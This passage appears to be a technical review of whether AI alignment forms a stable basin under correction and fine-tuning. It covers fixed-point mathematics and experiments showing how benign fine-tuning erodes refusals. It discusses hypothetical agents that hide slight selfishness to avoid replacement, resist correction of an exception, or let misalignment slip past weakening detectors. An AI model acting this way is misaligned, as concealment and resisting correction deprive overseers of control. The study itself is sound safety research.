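With c = 0.3, each step removes 30% of the gap, so a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.28, then 0.196, then 0.137. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues concern whether an agent has a motive to change its current values. If it has none, those values are a fixed point, but the basin argument also requires nearby values to move toward that point.

Revisions can introduce new errors too. Suppose each round adds an error of at most d, and the agent cooperates with correction only while the gap is at most r. The values within r of h then form a trapping region if

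(1 − c)r + d < r, or equivalently d < cr.

With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the agent stays in the region as long as each new error is below 0.15. If the errors are at most d = 0.03, the gap eventually falls to about d/c = 0.1 or less, but it never reaches zero.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, lists three requirements that correspond to conditions on F:

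| Requirement | Condition on the map | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is willing to revise its goals, and remains willing | F is not the identity near h | Flaws persist |
| Revision aims at what people want | F moves v toward h | The agent improves by some other standard |
| Revision makes net progress and never leaves the basin | F sends a region around h into its own interior | New errors outpace corrections |

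The essay acknowledges that an agent must already be approximately aligned to care about what people want. It also describes net progress as a large and difficult research project that requires enough combined skill from the agent and its developers, so good intentions alone don't make d smaller than cr.

### Why the index cannot settle the question

The argument requires stability, which a nonzero index does not establish. Suppose an agent has three flaws. Each revision halves the one developers can see and makes the other two, which nobody can detect, 10% worse. At the aligned equilibrium, I − DF has 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 on its diagonal. The determinant is positive, so the index is +1, the same as if all three flaws were shrinking. The equilibrium would survive small changes to F, but a hidden flaw that starts at 0.01 would exceed 0.5 at the 42nd revision.

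If only one flaw were growing, the index would be −1, which would disprove the claim that the equilibrium attracts nearby values. An index computation can therefore sometimes refute the basin argument but never confirm it. Confirming it requires bounding F's effect on every value in the region.

### Flaws that testing does not reveal

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that hidden flaws are the main problem. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, which are easy to fix, but after that the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For AI, the storm is the situation after a system has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its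 own motives. Gillen thinks developers lack the theory they need for this. Training on examples of a problem can also hide it without removing its cause, which destroys the evidence that the problem exists.

Gillen thinks the agent's help does not solve this problem because the agent is also guessing about how it will change. One commenter asked why the agent could not warn people as the changes begin. Gillen accepts that this could sometimes work but expects many changes to be abrupt, just as a person who notices that a habit serves no purpose usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that people often take years to abandon a habit, and that religious believers tend to lose their faith in stages, with doubts that others can notice.

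The basin essays' author objected that a more capable agent can repair more of its own flaws, and that an agent which reasons well about evidence always remains open to correction. Gillen answered that this openness ends once the agent has learned all it expects to learn from people about their values, because it then has no reason to defer to them. The essays' author largely accepts this, but expects the agent to understand human values at least as well as we do by then. If it doesn't, people lose the ability to correct the agent while a flaw remains.

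Gillen concludes that the iterative approach is nearly certain to fail, and reports some success persuading Max Harms, whose plan to make corrigibility an AI's central goal had relied on the basin. Gillen bases this estimate on imagined ways that various designs could pass every test and still go wrong. These scenarios are a good reason not to assume a trapping region exists, but they are too speculative to support near certainty that none does.

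### Keeping goals stable while learning

Another objection is that an agent cannot stay corrigible unless it can keep its goals stable while it learns and reflects. For example, an agent that adopts its supervisor's attitudes might learn how much the supervisor loves a friend, come to care about the friend too, and resolve to obey every order except one that would harm the friend. It may then resist a correction that would remove this exception, even though it did not intend to become incorrigible.

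Defenders reply that more intelligent agents should be better at keeping their goals stable, and that an agent that wants to remain corrigible will avoid changes that threaten its corrigibility. Critics answer that an agent can't know what an idea will do to its goals until it has had the idea, and that it may become dangerous before it becomes good at protecting its goals.

The map F changes with each new insight. McGehee's result on intensity would cover these changes if each were below a known threshold, but nobody knows how to bound the effect of an idea the agent has not yet had.

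Some critics also point to the number of ways in which an agent can change. If corrigibility had an independent 99.999% chance of recovering from a disturbance in each of a million directions, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of recovering in all of them. But the chances are not independent if one mechanism corrects every kind of error. The wish to be what the overseer wants could be such a mechanism, but whether it covers every direction is disputed and cannot be settled by counting directions.

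### A stable attractor and its rivals

The claim that a fully corrigible agent stays corrigible after small disturbances requires only some trapping region around it, however small. A stronger claim is that developers who roughly succeed will get an agent that corrects the remaining flaws. This requires a trapping region large enough to contain the developers' likely mistakes, with no other state inside it where the agent could settle. An agent could therefore be very good at staying corrigible even if most near misses ended up somewhere else.

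Critics have suggested several rivals:

- an agent that is mostly aligned but slightly selfish, and hides it;
- an agent that is kind but paternalistic;
- an agent whose values are sticky, meaning that it resists changing them, and which conceals this.

Defenders reply that a slightly selfish agent has no reason to become more selfish. To change its values, it needs some standard by which they are wrong, and the available standard, what its creators intended, favors no selfishness at all. But slight selfishness can prevent this correction without attracting agents that have other values. It only has to be a fixed point, where an agent keeps the values it has, and a slightly selfish agent that expects developers to replace it has a motive to hide its selfishness and stay as it is.

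Defenders accept that a sufficiently selfish agent would reject correction, so there is a threshold somewhere. The index supports this if the space of values is shaped like a ball and all equilibria are regular. The indices must then sum to +1. An aligned attractor and a selfish one contribute +1 each, so at least one other equilibrium must have index −1. On a line, that equilibrium would separate the two basins. The index does not determine how far it lies from the aligned values.

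An agent can behave almost exactly like a corrigible one and still be outside the basin. One example is an agent that does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it will never let a species of Amazonian frog die out. The exception would hardly ever affect its behavior, but the agent would work against any attempt to remove the exception.

### When the overseer's values are wrong

Even a perfect basin around the overseer's values may not be enough. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that overseers may themselves have distorted values, for example because they overweight a current ideology or avoid arguments against their beliefs. The overseer and the AI together would then need a second basin, around the values that the overseer ought to have. If that basin exists, approaches that don't rely on corrigibility might also work, which would weaken Christiano's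 case for preferring corrigibility.

One commenter on the essay replies that the basin may be thick in some directions and thin in others, and that a system looking for mistakes in its own reasoning could correct them faster than it makes new ones. Another commenter doubts that there is a single end state, since the AI learns from people whose opinions it has helped shape.

A small change to the model illustrates that doubt. In each round, the agent now closes 30% of the gap while the overseer drifts 10% of the way toward the agent. If the overseer starts at 0 and the agent at 0.4, they end up agreeing at 0.1, so a quarter of the agent's original error has become part of the overseer's values. Every state in which the two agree is a fixed point, so convergence does not guarantee that they settle on the overseer's original values.

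### Does alignment drift?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine the opposite possibility in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They hypothesize that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. Developers correct the misalignment they detect, so the kind that escapes their tests accumulates, which would make hidden misalignment the attractor.

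The argument resembles the one for rising entropy, since alignment is a very specific arrangement that random changes tend to destroy. But Clymer and colleagues note that misalignment which passes every test is also very specific. Drift in one direction requires an asymmetry, such as far more ways to be covertly misaligned than aligned. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether real models have such an asymmetry.

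A simulation included 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy their misalignment was to detect. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Agents that drift quickly tend to get caught, which leaves those that drift slowly. When fewer of the original agents were slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

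A second simulation trained a four-parameter model against a detector of misalignment. Each correction made the model more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable, until the detector rated the model as fully aligned when it had largely lost its alignment. Adding a penalty for distorting the detector prevented this. Such a penalty could arise naturally if the detector relied on representations that the model also needed for its tasks.

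Their fine-tuning experiment was inconclusive. Llama-70B barely drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasons in a mostly benign way, although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either false or harmless in practice. That guess fits the retraining loops of Roe and colleagues, in which traits mostly faded or stayed constant. However, a fading trait could be a good one, and neither result shows an agent repairing its own values.

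### When outsiders choose the data

The basin argument depends on the agent's choice, which fine-tuning by a customer removes. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer's data fix the answers in advance, so the agent's preferences do not enter the update. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behavior has some influence because the rewards depend on its outputs, but the customer still decides what to reward.

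Stability can even work against alignment. A training procedure is stable if it brings models with very different starting parameters to similar behavior. Most procedures are largely stable, since training usually begins from random numbers, but the same stability lets later training erase what earlier training achieved. Structural stability is a separate question of whether a slightly different dataset or learning rate would give much the same result. Both questions also apply to the researchers who design the training, and a team that settles on the same method wherever it starts may still settle on a bad one.

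Suppose aligned values are at 0, and each round of fine-tuning moves the model 10% of the way toward 1. If the model can remove 30% of the error after every round, the error levels off at about 0.19, well inside a basin of radius 0.5. Without these corrections, the model leaves the basin in the seventh round. A single run that moves the model 60% of the way to 1 puts it outside the basin, and letting it revise its values afterwards no longer helps.

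Corrigibility may make such changes easier. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to critics who complain that safety researchers worry about an AI that resists retraining, but also about one that doesn't, because it is easy to turn evil. The essay defends corrigibility because developers need to be able to fix their mistakes. But an agent that defers to whoever controls it will also help a malicious customer. In the formula for F, the customer's h then replaces the developer's. The map remains a contraction and the index stays +1, but the equilibrium moves to the customer's values.

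## How safety training fares under fine-tuning in experiments

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also made aligned models less safe, so a customer can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Newer studies measure how often this happens and identify which part of the model changes.

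Almost all the models in these studies are ordinary Transformers, which have no equilibrium and therefore no boundary margin in the strict sense. Two quantities play a similar role. One is the gap in score between a refusing token and the highest-scoring compliant token. The same kind of gap protects a fixed text in a revision loop. The other is how far the parameters can move before safety fails.

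### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Most runs used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. Each run lasted 200 steps. The researchers then sent every model 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers.

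In 84 of the 138 models, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For the seven main models, the result depended heavily on the data:

| Training data | LoRA runs that weakened refusals | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
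| Code-Alpaca (programming) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, damaged safety training more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 54–84% after full fine-tuning on the instruction data.

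A guarantee has to specify which fine-tuning runs it covers, and these results make it hard to define a safe set of runs by their training data. Fine-tuning on GSM8K barely changed harmful compliance in six of the seven models but raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Changing only the random seed also changed harmful compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Cao and colleagues used linear probes to find out what had changed inside the models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, fitted here to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the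 last token before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other models.

One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. They scored it on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. In the original Llama model, just before the model answered, the request scored 1.02. After training on GSM8K it scored 1.01, and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca it scored 0.52, and the model began writing a plan for the robbery.

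The margin therefore seems large for recognizing harmful requests and small for refusing them. If developers defined the aligned region by the internal state at the end of the request, all 138 models would pass, including those that helped with crimes. The distance the state moves is also a poor measure of safety. In the models with weakened refusals, the state at the end of the request moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless states, but the probe still worked because the movement didn't reduce the separation the probe measures.

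Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the gap between refusal and compliance more directly. They fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer) rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. At each layer of one model, they converted the internal state into token scores and subtracted the highest score of any compliant token from the highest score of any refusing token. Before fine-tuning, the average difference became positive near the output, favoring refusal. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, and the difference never became positive.

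A hundred examples were enough to eliminate the gap. Because the gap is small, the damage is also easy to reverse. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50%.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Such a model may give harmful answers to ordinary questions, whereas a model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests.

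According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA update. Its form depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions directly. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately and compares each harmful training set with a matching harmless one. An aligned region defined by only one kind of behavior could miss most of the change.

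Two datasets with the same answers can affect a model very differently, depending on how the data frames those answers. When researchers present the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappears.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces broad misalignment after fine-tuning to a few directions in the model's internal state. These directions exist before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated kinds of bad data. With ordinary fine-tuning, broad misalignment reached 27.7%. Removing the directions from the internal state throughout fine-tuning reduced it to 0.0%, while adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference. These results suggest that the margin is small in a few directions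 of the internal state, and that limiting the weight updates would not necessarily protect it.

Changing the training schedule may not let a customer teach the narrow task without the broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. If the new loss has no aligned minimum within reach, the persistence theorem can't guarantee that aligned behavior survives. Their search doesn't rule out such a minimum, but it suggests that ordinary training rarely finds one.

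Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Researchers can therefore measure some of the vulnerability in advance, as they could with a boundary margin. But the prediction is statistical, so unlike a margin, it can be wrong for any particular run.

### The flat-geometry estimate

Unrelated fine-tuning often damages safety much more than one might expect, given that safety appears to depend on relatively few directions among a model's billions of parameters. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how small the damage would be if fine-tuning almost entirely missed those directions, and proposes a reason why the actual damage is often larger.

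They define alignment loss as the drop in the average log probability that a model gives to ideal answers. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the loss is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the model's output probabilities. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small movement does the most damage, and together they span the sensitive subspace.

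Suppose that fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance η in a completely random direction. In n dimensions, the expected alignment loss is about

η² · (sum of F's eigenvalues) / 2n.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters and ten sensitive directions with equal eigenvalues, and all other eigenvalues are zero. A random step then degrades alignment, on average, one hundred-millionth as much as a step of the same length in a sensitive direction. If fine-tuning were random, the safety margin would be very large in practice.

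### The Alignment Instability Condition

Fine-tuning is not random, because the gradient of a particular loss determines its direction. Springer and colleagues also point out that a run can start out harmlessly and then turn toward the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Almost all of F's total eigenvalue belongs to a few directions, and the eigenvalue in each of those directions is at least λ.
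- **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient at the start has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns toward the sensitive subspace as the parameters move, at a rate of at least γ. This rate gives more weight to directions in which movement does more damage.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can degrade alignment even when its initial gradient doesn't affect it. The alignment loss is 50y², the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, and the model starts at (0, 0). At that point the fine-tuning gradient has no y component, so training at first moves only x. Once x is positive, training also increases y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t², so the alignment loss is about 0.5t⁴. This is roughly 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1, and 8 at t = 2.

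In the general argument, movement into the sensitive subspace grows with the square of training time, and alignment loss grows with the square of that movement. Alignment loss therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16.

Developers would get very little warning of such growth. Halfway through the time a run takes to reach the largest loss they can accept, the loss would be only a sixteenth of that limit. Accepting 16 times as much loss would only double the time that a run could safely last.

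Springer and colleagues' result depends on several assumptions, including that the starting model is perfectly aligned, meaning that its answer probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. Real models fall short of this. Ministral-8B, for example, complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' tests before any fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues weaken the assumption in an appendix, but even the weaker version implies that no small parameter change could appreciably improve alignment.

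The theorem also covers only the early part of smooth, continuous training, and the proof has a gap there. It leaves an error term that could be as large as some multiple of t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small enough, so the fourth-power growth follows only if that error happens to be small. The example above avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic.

Even with a complete proof, alignment would degrade in this way only where the three conditions hold. Springer and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues dominate in two small models, which confirms the first condition there. They did not measure γ, which they say takes too much computation, or test whether alignment loss grows with the fourth power of time. Cao and colleagues' data suggest faster early growth. In their runs that weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after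 an eighth of the training steps, out of a final increase of 22. Fourth-power growth over the whole run would have produced 1/4,096 of the increase by then. However, compliance is a different measure from alignment loss, and the fourth-power law may hold only even earlier in training.

Springer and colleagues did measure how harmful the models became after fine-tuning. A judge model scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

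| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They conclude that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness, but Llama was no more harmful after LoRA fine-tuning on summaries or mathematics problems. For full fine-tuning, an overlap score that estimates ΔθᵀFΔθ distinguished most dangerous datasets from safe ones. It failed for one set of Alpaca examples that researchers had selected for their harmful effect, and it did not separate the datasets clearly for LoRA. The score requires the final weight change, so developers can compute it before testing a model's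 safety but not before training it.

Guo and colleagues' measurements fit this picture only in part. They also find that a few directions dominate the safety-related Fisher matrix. But alignment training had made its largest eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers, so the aligned model was in a flat region rather than a sharp one. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer had grown 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They think this sharpening is why refusals fail, but it could also be a symptom. They measure sharpness from the gradient of the log probability of a refusal, which tends to shrink as refusal becomes nearly certain and grow again as it becomes less likely. Their stronger evidence is that swapping internal states between the two models identified the final layer as the main place that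 determines refusal.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

Another way to estimate the margin is to change the parameters and see when safety fails. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved models in random directions and recorded the attack success rate. Safety stayed almost constant near the original parameters and collapsed abruptly farther away. They called the safe neighborhood a safety basin. Following their work, *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of bounded movements along two random directions for which the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold.

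Their VISAGE score summarizes the basin in one number. It is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate in percent, taken over all sampled points where the attacks don't always succeed. If the rate is 0% at half of these points and 80% at the other half, the score is (100 + 20)/2 = 60. Four models looked almost equally safe in ordinary tests, with attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%, but their VISAGE scores differed. Peng and colleagues use the score to indicate how risky each model is to fine-tune.

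More recently, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used VISAGE in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* to compare ways of choosing harmless training examples. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, selected by the size of the gradient that each example produces:

| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Attack success |
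|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Fine-tuning lowered the score in every case, so a second round would start with a smaller margin than the first. A margin computed for the original model therefore applies only to the total change from that model, so developers cannot reuse it for each new round.

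### What random directions can reveal

The boundary margin is a minimum over all directions, whereas VISAGE is an average over a sample of them. In a space with billions of dimensions, the two can differ enormously. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and becomes unsafe when one particular combination of them changes by 1. A random movement typically has to cover a distance of about 30,000 to change that combination by 1, because the movement is spread over all the dimensions. Testing random directions would then give an estimated tolerance of about 30,000, although the true margin is 1.

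Chen and colleagues found this kind of difference in real models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a certain noise level. They then searched for the worst direction and found that a short step along it destroyed safety and every other ability they tested. The directions of actual fine-tuning lay between these extremes:

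| Direction of movement | What happened to safety |
|---|---|
| Random | Unchanged over a wide range, then collapsed |
| Further training by the developer on similar data | Almost the same as for random directions |
| Training on Alpaca | Safe range narrower, with a sharper edge |
| Ten steps on harmful answers | Collapsed quickly, though other abilities survived |
| Worst direction found | Collapsed almost at once |

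Tests along random directions therefore measure how well a model tolerates undirected noise, and they can help rank models by risk. They don't show which way training will move the model or how far the edge is in that direction. Chen and colleagues also use the random-direction results to derive a bound that covers every direction, but it applies to a model with noise added to its parameters.

The flat floor and steep walls of a basin come partly from how researchers measure safety. When Chen and colleagues scored models by the probability of particular answers, the landscape was smooth, but when they let the models write answers and marked each one right or wrong, it formed a basin. A written answer stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable, so the probabilities can shift considerably before a test detects any change. An abrupt edge is therefore not evidence of a bifurcation.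 Chen and colleagues doubt that this threshold effect fully explains the basin, since the wording of answers often changed inside it while the answers stayed correct.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that when fine-tuning pushes a model out of its aligned behavior, the model tends to return to how it behaved before alignment. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior during alignment, and rebound, the tendency to return to that behavior faster the more deeply the model was aligned.

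Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing data, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. The model compresses three datasets together: a very large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and an even smaller one for fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning set grows, compression quality on each of the other two datasets changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression quality changes roughly 10,000 times as fast on the alignment data as on the pretraining data.

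Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weaker spring stretches more. To get a boundary margin from this comparison, suppose that each example contributes a loss of (θ − c)²/2, where c is the behavior that minimizes the loss on its dataset. The gradient of N such examples at a distance r from c is Nr, so the margin of a region with radius r is proportional to N. The pretraining data alone would give an equilibrium with a margin 10,000 times as large as that of the alignment data. If this picture is right, the pretrained equilibrium, which was never aligned, persists best.

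In experiments on models of various types and sizes, performance on the aligned behavior fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the models approached the pretrained distribution. This rebound was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models have wider basins, because basin width measures tolerance to random changes, while rebound is a change in a particular direction.

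Bach and colleagues' 2026 experiments offer some evidence that fine-tuning moves aligned models partway back toward their pretrained behavior. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, to measure how far each fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from those of the pretrained and aligned models. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen was 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one. With medium gradients, the distances were 0.18 and 0.17. Llama also moved toward its pretrained model, but even with the largest gradients it stayed much closer to the aligned model (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51).

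A more basic limitation is that the theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets as well as possible at once. It also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the old loss with a new one, so the pretraining data no longer influence training. Also, if a dataset's influence depended only on its size, 1,600 examples of any kind would affect every model in the same way. Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 instructions from Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven of their main models, while 1,600 mathematics problems did so in only one.

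### Persistent homology of internal states

Some researchers have looked for topological changes in the models themselves, using persistent homology rather than the index. This method tracks the clusters and holes in a cloud of points by connecting all points within a distance ε of each other and gradually increasing ε. As ε grows, clusters merge, and holes appear and later fill in. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 join into a single cluster with a hole in the middle at ε = 1. The hole fills in at ε of about 1.41, when the diagonals connect. The method records the values of ε at which each cluster and hole appears and disappears.

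*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* applies persistent homology during alignment training. The researchers trained four models to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 750 prompts and treated its internal state at the end of each prompt as one point. In Gemma-3-1B, the topology of these points changed fastest around step 20 for every training goal, and it differed between goals mainly toward the end of training.

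These changes in topology did not closely match changes in safety. In the three models that had only been pretrained, the topology reorganized while the refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed at 2–3%. In Phi-3, which already followed instructions, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the goal. The experiment also follows models as they acquire alignment, so it doesn't test whether alignment survives later fine-tuning.

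Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of states, whereas the index counts the fixed points of a map. In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) apply persistent homology to the rows of weight matrices to decide which matrices to leave untrained. They prove that if no distance between two rows changes by more than η, the scales at which clusters and holes appear and disappear can be matched so that none moves by more than η. These scales therefore change gradually with the weights, while the index stays constant and then jumps.

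Persistent homology provides no such margin for safety, because a cloud of states can keep its shape while the behavior reverses. Suppose fine-tuning swapped a model's internal states for harmful requests with those for an equal number of harmless ones, and left the later layers unchanged. The cloud would contain the same points, and so the same clusters and holes. But the model would comply with the harmful requests and refuse the harmless ones.

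The shape of the loss can also stay nearly the same while safety gets worse. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the parameters of Llama-3-8B along two directions before and after fine-tuning and compared how the loss curved. The pattern differed by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general instructions. They take this as evidence that the safety mechanisms remain in the model, and use the preserved shape to help restore refusals.

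## Checking the theorem's conditions on a real model

To claim that an aligned equilibrium will survive fine-tuning, the developers of a deep equilibrium or looped model would need four things for each prompt. They would need a region U of internal states that all lead to aligned behavior, a nonzero index on U, the boundary margin m, and a limit on how far fine-tuning moves the map. To get that limit, let Δθ be the change in the parameters, and let S be a number such that the map's output moves by at most S‖Δθ‖ at every state on the boundary of U. S measures the map's sensitivity to its parameters. The persistence theorem then covers every run for which

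S‖Δθ‖ < m.

The size of the update is the easy part, since developers can cap the number and length of the training steps.

The inequality is useful mainly before a fine-tuning run, or for prompts that nobody tests afterwards. After the run, developers can use the solver to find the new equilibrium for any prompt, which takes less work than computing an index and gives them more information.

### The index at a known equilibrium

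Once the solver has found an equilibrium, computing its index means finding the sign of det(I − Df). In the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model, the state for a full-length prompt has about 2.6 million numbers. Computing the determinant of a general matrix of that size takes about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and storing the matrix takes about 27 terabytes. But if each token's update depends only on that token and earlier ones, the determinant is the product of 2,048 smaller determinants, one for each token. Given the derivatives, computing these takes about 3 trillion operations, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

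The sign is the index of that one equilibrium. It is also the index of U only if U contains no others, and a local existence test can establish this. The Newton–Kantorovich test starts from an approximate equilibrium z₀ and uses two numbers. One is η, the length of the first step that Newton's method would take from z₀. The other, κ, limits how fast the derivative of z − f(z) changes nearby, relative to its value at z₀. If κη is below 1/2, there is an equilibrium within

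(1 − √(1 − 2κη)) / κ

of z₀, and no other within (1 + √(1 − 2κη))/κ.

For the cubic map with k = 5, suppose the solver stops at 0.21. Then η is about 0.0105 and κ is at most 18.5, so κη is about 0.195. The test proves that an equilibrium lies within 0.012 of 0.21 and that no other lies between 0.114 and 0.306. That interval has index +1 and a margin of 0.051, almost the largest available. In a large network, computing κ requires bounding second derivatives throughout a neighborhood. If the best available bound is loose, the test covers only a tiny region with a tiny margin.

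Other tests use interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for a formula over a whole box of inputs. Miranda's test checks that, for each coordinate i, zᵢ − fᵢ(z) is negative on the box's lower face in that coordinate and positive on the upper face. A box in n dimensions has only 2n faces, so the test takes little computation if the interval limits are tight enough to determine the sign on each face without subdividing it. A map that shrinks the largest coordinate difference between any two states meets Miranda's condition on every cube centered at its equilibrium, but Banach's theorem already proves more for such a map.

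Franek and Ratschan (2012), in *Effective Topological Degree Computation Based on Interval Arithmetic*, compare these tests with one based on Borsuk's theorem, which they consider the most powerful of the three. Passing Miranda's test implies a degree of +1 or −1, and passing Borsuk's implies an odd degree, so neither can confirm an index of 2. An equilibrium with that index also survives small changes.

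The determinant rule fails when det(I − Df) is zero. Game theorists used to handle such cases by changing the payoffs slightly and adding up the indices of all the equilibria that appeared nearby, without knowing how small the change had to be. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, replaces this with algebra. One example is a game in which three players each choose between two options, and all of them toss coins in equilibrium. If x, y and z are the amounts by which their probabilities differ from one half, the equilibrium conditions are

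x − y + xy = 0, y − z + yz = 0, z − x + zx = 0.

The matrix of derivatives at the origin has determinant zero. The last two equations give y = z/(1 + z) and x = z/(1 − z), and substituting these into the first gives 3z²/(1 − z²) = 0. The left side is positive for small nonzero z, so it does not change sign at z = 0, and the index is 0.

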